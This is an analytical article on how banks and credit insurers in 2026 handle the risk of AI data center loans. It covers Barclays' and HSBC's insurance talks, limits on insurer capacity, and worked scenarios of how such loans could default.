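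On November 6, Ehsan (2026) reported in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that an unnamed seller was offering about a dozen data center loans at once, one of them tied to the site in Oracle's notice. The seller was apparently cutting its exposure to the whole industry, since it would not need to offer so many loans if it doubted only one.

Yet the strongest companies could still raise money. Around the start of November, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion and SpaceX closed a $40 billion debt financing, according to Ma, while Oracle announced plans to raise $20 billion from stocks and bonds. Bank of America's analysts said capital remained ample for investment-grade companies and for projects backed by suppliers. OpenAI, by contrast, had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion.

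Even the strongest companies were under some strain. On October 30 the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta's credit from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about its spending plans. Meta was planning to raise $95 billion from shareholders, and a committee of its board argued for doing so "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Later in November, banks were tightening the terms of AI loans even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to a Reuters report cited in *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted article in The Culled Criterion.

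### Making room, or getting out?

Blakeley (2026) argues in *The AI boom is running out of credit* that investors always find the money for a company they believe will make endless profits, so a shortage of credit shows a lack of confidence. That may be true of investors who can put as much as they like into one industry. But a bank that has reached its limit for a sector has to refuse even a loan it fully believes in. Insurance would let it make the loan, so it could want cover without having lost any confidence in the borrower.

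The two motives lead to different behavior:

| | A bank that wants room to lend | A bank that is worried about its loans |
|---|---|---|
| Loans it asks insurers to cover | The biggest, including some to strong borrowers | The weakest, such as unfinished sites with neocloud tenants |
| Share it wants to insure | Enough to get back under its limits | As much as insurers will take |
| Selling at a steep discount | Avoids it | Accepts it |
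| New data center lending afterward | Continues or grows | Slows or stops |

The loans that end up insured are poor evidence of a bank's motive for seeking cover. Insurers will refuse the loans that look worst, so the policies will mostly cover healthy borrowers whatever the motive. The loans a bank asks to insure would be better evidence, but only the bank, its brokers and the insurers know which they are.

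New lending is the best evidence of whether the banks want insurance to reduce their risk or to make room for more loans. If Barclays insures $5 billion of data center loans and then makes $5 billion of new ones, it is as exposed to data centers as before. If it makes no new loans, it has reduced its risk. Neither bank has published figures that would show this, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge.

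The evidence suggests that Barclays wanted to make room for more lending. Bloomberg's sources gave that as the purpose, and the bank's results from the previous week fit it fairly well. Barclays announced a £500 million share buyback and set aside less money for bad loans, according to onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026). The lower provisions cover the whole bank, so they are weak evidence about data centers. The buyback is more useful evidence, because a bank desperate for capital wouldn't return about as much to shareholders as insurance on half of the $10 billion might free. Barclays was more likely short of room under its internal limits, or looking for a better return on each loan.

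It also had a reason to want more business, because its investment bank earned £3.13 billion in the quarter, less than the £3.32 billion analysts had expected, according to 杨. Arranging large loans earns fees, and a bank that has to turn down a hyperscaler's next project may lose the client's other business too.

The size of the cover Barclays wanted is weaker evidence of its motive. A bank worried about a loan would probably ask insurers to take 80% or 90% of it. Barclays wanted cover for "more than 50%", which could mean 55% or 90%, and only on some of the loans. Those could be the largest or the weakest.

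Making room for more AI loans is a less likely motive for HSBC, whose finance chief had just said that data center lending was not a significant part of its growth. The bank wasn't obviously short of capital either. It announced a buyback of up to $1 billion on October 27, and lower expected credit losses helped its quarterly earnings, according to Morningstar's *HSBC Profit Growth Misses, Plans $1 Billion Buyback* (2026).

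The best sign that HSBC was worried is its sale of a $300 million position in an Oracle data center's financing at about 85 cents on the dollar. Under the earlier assumptions about capital, the sale slightly reduced the bank's spare capital, so a wish to free capital is a poor explanation. If lenders would lose 35% of the loan in a default, giving up 15% to avoid that risk makes sense on average only if the chance of default over the life of the loan is above about 43%. HSBC may have had other reasons to sell, such as a limit on its exposure to Oracle, or it may already have written the loan down. But it probably would not have accepted that price if it had been happy with the loan.

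That was a single loan, and the wider insurance talks also covered projects outside AI. HSBC seems to have been trimming a small business and shedding the part it liked least, which is close to what its spokesperson called normal portfolio management.

The two motives also overlap. A bank sets a sector limit because it fears that many similar loans will fail together. When Barclays looks for room under such a limit, its loan arrangers may be eager to lend more while its risk managers are worried enough to insist on insurance first.

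### Was this just routine hedging?

Banks routinely buy credit insurance, and most of those in the IACPM survey said lending capacity was a main reason. A survey by the broker Willis, cited by Claims Journal, found that insurers had already taken on more data center risk by May 2026, so banks were buying this cover months before the October scare.

The amounts were less routine. Total cover held by all the banks in the IACPM survey grew by only about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Insuring half of Barclays' $10 billion would add five times that, for one bank and one industry. The timing was also unusual, because Deutsche Bank, ING, Société Générale, JPMorgan and Citigroup were all selling or hedging similar debt in the same few months. This suggests they faced a common problem.

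The word "routine" is little reassurance, because hedging was also ordinary business for banks during the telecom boom, and the loans still went bad. Telecom companies borrowed more than $1 trillion worldwide between 1998 and 2001, largely to build fiber-optic and mobile networks, and banks used swaps and similar deals to pass on some of the risk. Then WorldCom and many smaller borrowers failed. In a November 2002 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, credited those deals with moving losses from banks to insurers, pension funds and others.

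The US mortgage boom is a closer parallel to a bank hedging so it can keep lending. By the end of 2007, the insurer AIG had sold protection on about $527 billion of debt through swaps that worked much like insurance, according to its annual report. About $379 billion of that helped banks, mainly in Europe, reduce the capital they had to hold. Another $78 billion covered securities backed by pools of debt, including many risky US mortgages, and became a main cause of AIG's near-collapse in 2008.

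AIG had decided to stop covering new securities of that kind around the start of 2006. Merrill Lynch had used such protection to do more business. When the protection ran out, the bank kept creating the securities and held more of the risk itself, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. If Barclays is also using insurance to make room for more lending, the worrying sign would be if it kept lending after insurers turned it down.

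## How much data center credit risk can insurers take?

Credit insurers were keen on data centers in early 2024, but a little over two years later several could take on no more data center risk, according to an annual survey by the broker Willis, part of Willis Towers Watson (WTW). The survey asks insurers how much cover they can offer and what they like to insure.

In January 2024, Willis surveyed 59 insurers and found that they were keen to cover data centers, according to GTR's *Trade credit robust as political risk capacity contracts*. Project finance was among the types of lending they most wanted to cover. Insurers were also shifting from emerging markets toward richer countries. When Willis asked where they were most exposed, the US and UK made up 37% of the answers. A loan on a Texas data center leased to a big technology company would have fit these preferences well.

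Banks were also asking for more cover. The portfolio Willis arranges grew by 25% in 2023, according to WTW's *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2024* (2024), and the number of deals it took to insurers rose by 19% in 2024. The next survey, Ashworth's *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025* (2025), covered 75 insurers. Ashworth gave the previous year's number as 67, not 59, so the two counts may use different definitions.

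By May 2026, several sellers of non-trade credit insurance, which covers data center loans, had told Willis that they were close to their limits for data center risk or had already reached them, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal. The story doesn't give the number of insurers in the 2026 survey or the number that reported this. Alex Wolfson of Marsh, a competing broker, told CNBC in spring 2026 that insurers protecting data center lenders were starting to hit limits.

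The shortage is probably real, though it may be limited to some insurers. Two competing brokers gave much the same account of it. Brokers earn money when banks buy this cover, so they could gain by exaggerating a shortage to hurry their clients, and Wolfson mentioned that Marsh was working on solutions for lenders. But brokers have at least as much reason to reassure clients that they can find them cover.

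### What the $4 billion figure measures

In March 2026, Gallagher reported that insurers could offer more than $4 billion of cover on a single transaction. This is about 40% of Barclays' $10 billion, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share insurers could cover, because some factors would raise that share and others would lower it.

The $4 billion is the sum of the most that each insurer could cover on a single deal. Insurers that cover one loan can also cover the next, so the market can cover much more than $4 billion in total. Barclays' $10 billion is spread over many loans, and the bank would keep part of the risk on each.

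But insurers rarely offer their maximum. Ashworth gives the example of an insurer that could cover $150 million in theory but only ever covers $30 million or $50 million. If every insurer behaved like that, the $4 billion available for one loan would shrink to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. His example isn't a market average, and he found that some insurers had cut their theoretical maximums while increasing the amounts they typically covered.

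The record figure is also for deals with governments and state-controlled companies. Gallagher describes capacity for private borrowers as "not far behind" but doesn't give a total for non-trade loans. In the 2024 Willis survey, the maximum for trade credit was $3.57 billion per transaction, up 17% in a year. That averages only about $60 million for each of the 59 insurers.

These totals also don't account for sector limits. An insurer that can cover $100 million of a loan to a carmaker adds $100 million to the total, even if it has reached its limit for data center risk.

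### How much cover the banks would need

The table shows how much cover Barclays would need under different assumptions and how many $50 million lines, or individual insurers' shares, would provide it.

| What Barclays insures | Cover needed | Lines of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the risk on a quarter of the debt | $1.5 billion | 30 |
| 60% on half of the debt | $3 billion | 60 |
| 60% on half and 30% on the rest | $4.5 billion | 90 |
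| 50% on all of it | $5 billion | 100 |
| 90% on all of it | $9 billion | 180 |

The cover seems most likely to total between $3 billion and $6 billion, because Bloomberg reported that the banks sought protection on the whole $10 billion of loans but cover above 50% on only some of them.

The number of loans matters as much as the total amount. If Barclays insured half of 20 loans of $500 million each, it would need $250 million of cover per loan, or five lines of $50 million. If it insured half of five $2 billion loans instead, it would need $1 billion of cover per loan, so 20 insurers, more than a quarter of the 75 in the 2025 survey, would have to insure each loan. With lines of $30 million, it would need 34 insurers per loan. If the same 20 insurers provided $50 million each on all five loans, each would have $250 million of data center risk from Barclays alone.

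HSBC would have a much easier task. Insuring 60% of a $1 billion portfolio would take $600 million of cover, or 12 lines of $50 million, although it isn't clear that the bank wanted to insure that portfolio.

The size of the credit insurance business gives a very rough idea of how much data center risk insurers could hold. If insurers let data centers make up 5% to 10% of the $192 billion of cover in the IACPM survey, they could cover $10 billion to $19 billion. Insuring $5 billion for Barclays would use between a quarter and half of that. The 5% to 10% is an assumption, since insurers don't publish sector limits. The real ceiling could be higher because the survey leaves out many banks, but insurers have already used some of that capacity.

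Demand could easily exceed that range. If banks insured a quarter of the US data center loans made in 2025, at the average insured percentage in that survey, they would need about $13 billion of cover. So insurers can probably help a few banks get below their internal limits, but they can't take over most of the banks' risk from the AI build-out.

### What sets an insurer's limit

An insurer's limit for an industry depends on how much it could afford to lose if that industry collapsed, and therefore on its capital. A simple version of the calculation is:

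sector limit = loss the insurer can afford ÷ (share of loans that default × loss given default × share of losses the insurer keeps)

Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $60 million on data centers. In its worst plausible case, 30% of the insured loans default and lenders lose half of what they are owed. The insurer would lose 15 cents per dollar of cover, so it can write at most $400 million of cover. If a reinsurer takes half of every policy, that limit doubles to $800 million.

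The limit depends heavily on how bad a scenario the insurer assumes. If the insurer becomes more pessimistic and assumes that half of the loans default and lenders lose 60%, its limit with reinsurance falls to $400 million. An insurer that had already written $600 million would then be $200 million over its limit without selling another policy. Falling prices for data center loans could therefore have pushed some insurers to their limits in 2026 even if they had stopped adding loans.

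Insurers have little evidence for choosing between the two scenarios because the largest AI campuses are too new to have a long record of defaults.

Insurers also cap their exposure to each borrower and, like banks, need a cap for each tenant. If an insurer will take no more than $100 million of risk on Oracle, and it insures $50 million of the New Mexico loan and $50 million of the Texas and Wisconsin package, it has to refuse the next Oracle site, whoever owns it. It should also count its exposure to any company that guarantees the rent. It needs to read the leases to track these exposures reliably.

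Reinsurance raises individual insurers' limits more than the whole market's. Suppose 20 insurers each cover $50 million of a loan and pass half of it to the same three reinsurers. The reinsurers then hold $500 million of the risk, or about $167 million each, and they have sector limits too. In September 2026 Manuel Arrivé, who oversees reinsurer ratings for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Fitch, discussed reinsurers' caution about the build-up of data center risk, according to Reinsurance News' *Data centre*. In February, a source in Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* had said of physical damage cover, "Reinsurers just want way more data, and it isn't there yet". Insurers have even less experience of defaults on AI campuses.

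An insurer that has reached its limit can write new cover as existing loans are repaid. If its limit is $800 million and the loans last four years on average, it can write about $200 million of new cover a year. If developers can't sell the bonds that normally repay construction loans, and the loans last six years instead, the amount of new cover falls to about $133 million a year. The weak bond market that kept loans on banks' books in 2026 would therefore also have kept insurers at their limits, if their policies lasted as long as the loans.

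### Where more capacity could come from

The simplest source of additional cover is more insurers. Howden Re reported that new insurers entered the credit and political risk market in 2025 and that existing ones offered more cover per risk. The new entrants are more useful for data centers because they haven't yet insured any data center loans, while an existing insurer can't offer more cover once it has reached its limit for the sector.

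Credit insurance has been profitable enough to attract insurers. In the first half of 2025, claims were equal to 26% of premiums for US credit, surety and fidelity insurance, compared with 57% for major US commercial insurance. Howden Re treats the US credit, surety and fidelity market as a rough proxy for the global one. The 26% figure may understate eventual losses on the newest policies, because loans that default usually do so years after they are made.

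Insurers need experienced underwriters, the people who decide which risks to take, as well as money, and Howden Re found a shortage of them. It also warned that some insurers' managers see credit insurance as a niche they might abandon after bad losses. If they did, their existing policies would still protect the bank, but it could struggle to replace that cover when it expired. New capacity may also free less of a bank's capital if it comes from insurers with weaker ratings than Lloyd's of London, whose rating rose from A+ to AA- in December 2023, according to GTR.

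Insurers could also change what they cover. Marsh was working on portfolio and excess-of-loss policies for lenders, according to Recamara in *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*. An excess-of-loss policy pays for losses above a set amount, up to a maximum. For example, a bank with $5 billion of data center loans could keep the first $250 million of losses and insure the next $500 million, instead of insuring half of every loan.

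| Loss on the $5 billion | Insurers pay with 50% cover | Insurers pay with excess-of-loss cover |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $750 million | $375 million | $500 million |
| $1.5 billion | $750 million | $500 million |

The excess-of-loss policy uses much less of the insurers' capacity, because they can lose at most $500 million, compared with $2.5 billion under the ordinary cover. But it concentrates their losses in the years when many data centers default, so an insurer would be unwise to treat it as only a fifth as risky. It also leaves the bank with all losses above $750 million.

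Insurers could also pass risk to investors by selling securities, as they already do for hurricanes. Buyers of these catastrophe bonds earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. Kelly Kinzer, head of construction and surety at the insurer Zurich, expects talks about similar deals for data centers to become more necessary, but said in June that the market was "not there today", according to Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026). The average data center project in Zurich's portfolio had grown from $150 million to $3 billion in five years.

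Kinzer's idea would do little for Barclays directly, because investors in these securities bear the risk of damage to a data center, not the risk that it loses money. Insurers would have to create a different security that paid out on loan defaults, similar to an SRT, and compete with banks for many of the same investors.

Lloyd's has discussed having big banks put money into the syndicates or groups of insurers that cover data centers. Rachel Turk, its chief of market performance, told Insurance Insider that the sums were too large for the insurance market alone. The idea could work for fire or storm damage, but it would be partly circular for loan defaults, since banks would be helping to insure their own industry's loans.

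### What more cover would cost

Credit insurers and reinsurers reported lower prices across the business in an early 2026 survey by ICISA (2026), but an insurer close to its exposure limit has no reason to discount cover for data center debt.

In the earlier example of a $500 million loan, insurers' expected loss was 0.7% a year of the amount they covered. The bank broke even at a premium of about 1.5%, so it would pay no more than that. A premium between the two could benefit both sides if it also covered the insurers' expenses. An insurer using the last of its capacity would want a premium near the top of that range.

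The range shrinks if the insurer thinks the borrower is riskier than the bank does. Suppose the bank still thinks the chance of default is 2% a year, but the insurer thinks it is 4%. With a 35% loss on each default, the insurer's expected loss doubles to 1.4%. That leaves only about 0.1 percentage points for its expenses and profit, so the deal probably fails even if the insurer has plenty of capital.

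A bank at its internal limit might pay more than 1.5%, because the cover would let it earn fees on its next loan. Higher prices could therefore bring in some new insurers, but would also make the insured loans less profitable and give banks less reason to make more of them.

### When one group covers the loan, the building and the bonds

Insurers are exposed to data centers in at least three ways. They cover loans, insure buildings against damage, and invest premiums in bonds that pay for the same buildings. Different subsidiaries of one insurance group can do all three, each with its own limit.

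Suppose a group covers $50 million of a loan on a campus, provides $200 million of its property insurance and owns $100 million of bonds that depend on the same rent. If lenders and bondholders recover 65% after a default, the group loses:

| What happens | Property insurance | Loan cover | Bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the campus, and property insurance repays the debt | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing | $200 million |
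| The tenant fails, and the campus is undamaged | Nothing | $17.5 million | $35 million | $52.5 million |
| Fire destroys the campus, and property insurance is too small to prevent a default | $200 million | $17.5 million | $35 million | $252.5 million |

All three losses occur together only in the last case, when the building is underinsured. Insurers disagree about how common that is. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimates the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion and predicts that insurers will be unable to cover them fully. Lenders have pushed owners to insure the full value, but Kinzer said there "simply is not enough" cover.

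Alastair Swift of Willis disagreed in July, saying "The capacity is there," according to InsuranceERM (2026), and he wanted owners to use data to work out how much they need. This doesn't contradict Willis's May report of full insurers, because Swift was talking about damage to buildings and those insurers were covering loans. One event rarely destroys a whole campus. David Hayhow of the broker Lockton told Insurance Insider that a $10 billion data center made up of separate buildings might have as little as $3 billion truly at risk. If he is right, the case in the last row of the table should be rare.

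A tenant's failure costs the group less at any one site, but it can affect many sites at once. If the group had the same exposure to 20 campuses and six of them lost their tenants in a slump, it would lose $315 million, more than in the worst fire. A single disruption could also cause property losses at several nearby data centers if they rely on the same power supply. Greg Case, chief executive of the broker Aon, warned in late October that clusters of data centers could make cover harder to get and complicate developers' borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Aon CEO Greg Case Says Data Center Clusters Could Limit Debt Access* (2026).

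Some insurers sell more than one of these kinds of cover. Liberty sells credit insurance to banks, and Insurance Insider lists it among the main providers of construction cover for data centers. Fidelis leads a group of insurers that covers data center construction, and it also has a credit and political risk team. Neither company is known to have covered both a loan and a building at the same site. Marsh's Kate Fairhead noticed that insurers had begun bringing together underwriters from four or five departments to discuss a single data center, which suggests they saw the problem.

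The bond holdings are harder to measure. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that US life insurers' holdings of private, hard-to-sell bonds reached $807 billion in 2025. Only part of that is data center debt, but even 1% would be about $8 billion, more than Barclays probably wanted to insure. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, has begun to examine the credit risk of insurers' data center investments. One question is whether the bonds deserve their ratings, which help determine how much capital a US life insurer must hold. If the ratings are too high, the insurer holds too little capital.

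Losses on those bonds wouldn't necessarily reduce what Barclays could claim, because many life insurers don't sell credit insurance and subsidiaries of the same group usually hold separate capital. But a parent company might have less money to support a struggling credit insurer if its life insurance business was losing money on the same tenants. S&P Global Ratings didn't expect data center insurance to affect insurers' ratings in the near term, because the amount of risk each company kept was still fairly small.

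### Small revenue, large exposure

In November, analysts at the research firm Autonomous estimated that data centers would add only about 1% to the commercial property and casualty insurance market through 2030, Reinsurance News reported. Other forecasts are higher. S&P expected about $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, and Aon forecast $134 billion over the five years to 2030, or roughly $27 billion a year. Brokers such as Aon have an interest in high forecasts. Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, has warned against getting "overly breathless" about data centers.

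If Autonomous is right, most large insurers have little to gain by stretching their limits for data centers. But a business that adds 1% to revenue can cause a much larger share of losses, especially in credit insurance, where premiums are small compared with the amounts covered. Insurers that covered $5 billion of Barclays' loans at an annual premium of 1% would collect $50 million a year. If 30% of the loans defaulted and lenders lost half of what they were owed on those loans, the insurers would pay $750 million, or 15 years of premiums.

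## What could make data center loans default?

A data center loan defaults when the project runs out of cash, which can happen before the building opens, while a tenant is using it, or when the loan falls due. Suppose a developer builds a 1-gigawatt campus for $11 billion, the middle of Cleary Gottlieb's range for a building without computers. Assume that banks lend $8 billion at 7%, so interest is $560 million a year, and that once the tenant moves in, its rent brings in $1.1 billion a year after running costs. The developer then has $540 million a year left after paying interest.

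### A building that opens late

Developers planned to finish 140 data centers in 2026, but in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of them would open late or not at all (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Sightline had counted only nine canceled projects by then. Latitude Media reported that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. These borrowers often have the least spare cash.

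Late power is a common cause. In *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor*, construction lawyers Adra, Geyer and Dahl also warn of slow equipment deliveries and too few workers.

Delay has also become much more expensive. In spring 2026, one tenant demanded $1 million for each day its building was late, according to Vaughan's *Data Center Late Fees Hit $5 Million or More Per Day*. Within months, new contracts had penalties above $5 million a day, Mike Mathews of the broker Marsh says in 张's *延期一天罚款500万美元，AI数据中心埋下新的债务风险*. Marsh sells insurance against these penalties, so it gains when developers worry about them. But an executive at the investment firm KKR, which doesn't sell that insurance, bet that late penalties would bankrupt more developers than interest rates would.

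At a penalty of $5 million a day, a two-month delay costs the developer about $300 million. The rent in the example is $3 million a day, so the developer loses more from the penalty than from the missing rent. 张 reports that tenants ask for such large penalties because an AI lab with idle chips can lose several times the penalty in revenue.

The developer also has to keep paying interest. Construction loans usually set aside money for interest up to the planned opening date, but after that the developer has to find the money elsewhere.

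| Delay | Penalties | Interest with no rent coming in | Total | Time to earn it back after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $150 million | $47 million | $197 million | 4 months |
| 2 months | $300 million | $93 million | $393 million | 9 months |
| 6 months | $900 million | $280 million | $1.18 billion | 26 months |

The last column assumes that every dollar left after interest goes toward the shortfall and that the developer repays no principal. The owners have already spent their $3 billion on the building. Unless they or a new lender add cash, a developer with one project could default after a two-month delay, even though the building will be sound when it opens.

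If the tenant takes the penalty as free rent instead, the developer needs less cash immediately. The $300 million penalty equals a little over three months' rent, so the campus earns nothing for about five months in all, while interest comes to about $246 million. A six-month interest reserve would cover this, but a three-month reserve would not.

Ordinary construction insurance doesn't pay out when a power company connects the site late, because nothing has been damaged. Some developers have negotiated better protection. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centers, for example, bought 19 months of delay cover for a site in Texas and got a lease that its tenant can't end over certain kinds of delay.

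Without a lease like that, a long enough delay can cost the project its tenant. In October 2026 Microsoft ended its agreement to rent AI computing capacity from the neocloud Nscale at a site in Loughton, England. Construction had fallen behind, and the grid operator could not supply enough power until the 2030s, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Nscale says it is looking for other sources of power, and its other contracts with Microsoft continue. A bank that had lent only against Loughton would have a site with no tenant and little power to offer the next one, and Microsoft's excellent credit would not have protected the loan. A bank that had lent to Nscale as a whole would still have the other contracts behind its loan.

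Local opposition may cause more delays, though the evidence conflicts. On October 23, S&P Global Ratings warned that delays could weaken the credit quality of data center projects. 董's *警告“下调评级”数据中心* (2026) reports that S&P had tracked 146 delayed or canceled US projects, about three-quarters of them linked to local opposition. But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* estimates that local bans have held up only 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. Both could be right, because residents can stop a project through lawsuits, zoning votes or protest without a formal ban.

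The midterm elections in November added to the concern. About 40% of planned US capacity is in states that want a pause (Stock and Thornton, 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*). The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Tom's Hardware reports that 38 gigawatts are due to open in 2027. The capacity at risk is five times that, so much of it is probably years from construction and has no bank loan to default on. A pause would mostly reduce banks' future business, and it could make finished buildings more valuable.

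### An outage after opening

Some leases require the landlord to keep power and cooling running almost without a break, commonly 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that a single 45-minute outage could cost a data center 40% of its yearly cash flow if the contract enforced that requirement strictly. RBC Capital Markets estimated that a month at unsafe temperatures could bring a penalty of up to $150 million. 张 cites both figures.

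In the example, an outage that cut the $1.1 billion by 40% would leave $660 million, enough to pay the $560 million of interest. A second such outage in the same year would leave $220 million and probably cause a default. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, because outages rarely trigger policies that require physical damage, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026).

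The lender's risk depends on who runs the building. Under a "triple net" lease, the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent, and often takes on more of the operating risk. The rating agency KBRA reports that some projects' cash flow is less predictable than others' because their lease types differ.

### A tenant that can't pay

Neoclouds are the tenants most likely to fail, because they borrow heavily and their income depends on the price of computing. If that price falls, a neocloud earns less but still owes the same rent.

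If a neocloud fails, the data center it rents is still there. An expert told Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, that "the assets may be sold or there might be a change of control," and he expected them to be repriced. This reassures the neocloud's customers more than its lenders, because the lenders bear the loss if the new price is lower.

If the campus stands empty for nine months before a new tenant moves in at 30% less rent, the developer has to find $420 million to pay interest during the gap. After that, it earns $770 million a year, which still covers the interest. But if the loan requires the developer to repay the whole $8 billion in equal installments over 15 years, it owes about $878 million a year, including interest, and even a 20% fall in rent would leave it barely able to cover the payments. A loan that defers principal lets the developer withstand a larger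 fall in rent, but leaves a large debt due at the end.

A long lease protects the lender less than it seems to when the tenant is financially weak. If a bankrupt tenant gives up its lease, section 502(b)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code limits the landlord's claim for future rent to the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. With 12 years left, the landlord could claim less than two years' rent and would probably collect only part of it.

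The limit generally doesn't protect a guarantor that is still solvent. If a hyperscaler guarantees the whole lease, the lender can seek 12 years of rent from it instead of relying on a claim in the neocloud's bankruptcy. A guarantee that covers only rent already due is worth much less.

Hyperscalers are strong, but they are using up cash. S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to spend more than they earn in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to ChannelWise, a technology trade site. The agency also thinks the biggest technology companies have more AI-linked liabilities than investors know about. Its lead analyst saw no need to change any ratings when the agency gave that view on October 19, as Jones (2026) reported in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*.

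The risk of default is gradual and depends on AI revenue, and the evidence above doesn't suggest that Microsoft will soon miss rent payments. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) generally assumes that revenue will accelerate from 2028 while spending grows more slowly. If that doesn't happen, the weaker companies on the list would have less money to honor their guarantees just as more of their neocloud partners needed that support.

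### A loan that falls due too soon

A project can pay every dollar of interest and still default because nobody will refinance it. Suppose the $8 billion loan requires no principal until its fifth year and then falls due all at once. A new lender wants the rent to be at least 1.4 times the interest, so the most it will lend is:

new loan = yearly rent ÷ (1.4 × interest rate)

| | New loan at 7% interest | New loan at 10% interest |
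|---|---|---|
| Rent stays at $1.1 billion | $11.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Rent falls by 30% | $7.9 billion | $5.5 billion |

Higher interest or lower rent alone leaves a gap of about $100 million, which the owners would probably fill to keep an $11 billion campus. Both together leave a gap of $2.5 billion, and the owners might hand the campus to the bank instead. Both could easily happen at the same time, because lenders would want more interest if falling demand for AI had pushed down rents.

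Some neoclouds already have very little time to refinance. In October, Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the junk bond market was on hold until after the midterms, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Such a loan makes sense if the market reopens within the year.

Chips make refinancing harder because they age much faster than buildings. According to S&P Global, data center owners typically spend about $3 on equipment, including chips and cooling, for every $1 on the building. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) argues that chips pledged to lenders lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans. He points out that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022, fell about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025.

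Whether he is right depends on the loan's terms. Suppose a neocloud borrows $70 against $100 of chips, and the chips' value falls as fast as that rental price. If it repays the loan evenly over five years, it owes $42 after two years and the chips are worth $43, just enough to cover the debt. If it had borrowed $80 instead, it would owe $48. If it had borrowed $70 but paid only interest for the first two years, it would still owe $70. In both cases, the lender would lose money by selling the chips.

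The decline has not continued everywhere. Mathews told the reporters that by fall 2026, older chips were holding their value or even rising in price because supply was short. These prices help neoclouds pay rent and refinance, but they are a poor basis for a five-year loan because more supply could push them down again. Banks that lent only against buildings are less directly exposed to chip prices. Feeley expects most of the value left after a default to be in sites with working power connections, which favors those banks over lenders whose only collateral is chips.

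### Ratings and the record of past defaults

In its October warning, S&P Global Ratings described the effect of local bans on ratings as limited so far and named rent penalties and the tenant's right to leave as the main ways delays could hurt credit, 董 reports. Earlier in 2026, it had called its ratings of data center ABS stable, according to Traders Union's *S&P Global says data center ABS ratings remain steady*. The two views are consistent because ABS usually finance finished buildings with tenants, while delays threaten unfinished ones. In December, S&P said that weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access to markets sooner in 2027, though it didn't expect credit to shut off entirely, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

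Project finance has a much longer record, and it is a good one. A Moody's study of bank loans to projects from 1983 to 2015 found that 6.7% defaulted within ten years. The 2% yearly chance of default in the earlier examples adds up to about 18% over ten years, which is much higher than the average for projects.

Lenders also recovered most of their money on project loans that defaulted. Global Credit Data's *Recovery Rate Report 2026* (2026) covers 1,134 defaulted project loans that 32 banks have reported since 2000. The banks recovered 80% on average, the same figure Moody's found in an earlier study covering 1983 to 2014, according to OER Live. If data center loans matched both averages, lenders would lose about 1.3% of their money over ten years (6.7% default rate × 20% loss on defaulted loans).

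There are good reasons to doubt that past recovery rates on project loans will hold for data centers. Global Credit Data has no data center category, and recoveries in its other categories ranged from 71% for infrastructure and transport to 91% for projects it classes as "intangibles". Lenders recovered 81% on telecom projects, which are perhaps the closest to data centers, but the data cover only 55 of them.

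Default risk also depends on a loan's age. In Moody's data, projects in their first three years defaulted about as often as companies with the stronger junk ratings. By the seventh year, they defaulted only about as often as A-rated companies. If nearly all of a bank's AI loans are new, most are in their riskiest years at the same time, so a ten-year average default rate understates their current risk.

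Data centers' own record is too short to show how risky their loans are. S&P's new dashboard covers 32 rated deals in North America worth $105.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026). Even if each deal had a 2% chance of default in a year and the defaults were unrelated, there would be a 52% chance of no defaults that year. A year without defaults therefore wouldn't show whether the market was safe or fairly risky.

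Past projects did worst when a group of them relied on the same wrong assumption. Global Credit Data found that recoveries were lowest in 2011 and 2012, mainly because of Spanish and Italian infrastructure and US energy projects. Toll roads earned less from traffic than their lenders had expected. Then Spain and Italy cut their solar subsidies, and defaults on renewable energy projects peaked in 2014.

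Lenders nevertheless recovered an average of 98% on the solar loans in the database. People still wanted the electricity, so a default could more often mean rescheduling the repayments than being left with a worthless plant. Data center lenders could hope for the same result after a delay or a tenant's bankruptcy, as long as someone still wants the computing power.

### Why many loans should hold up

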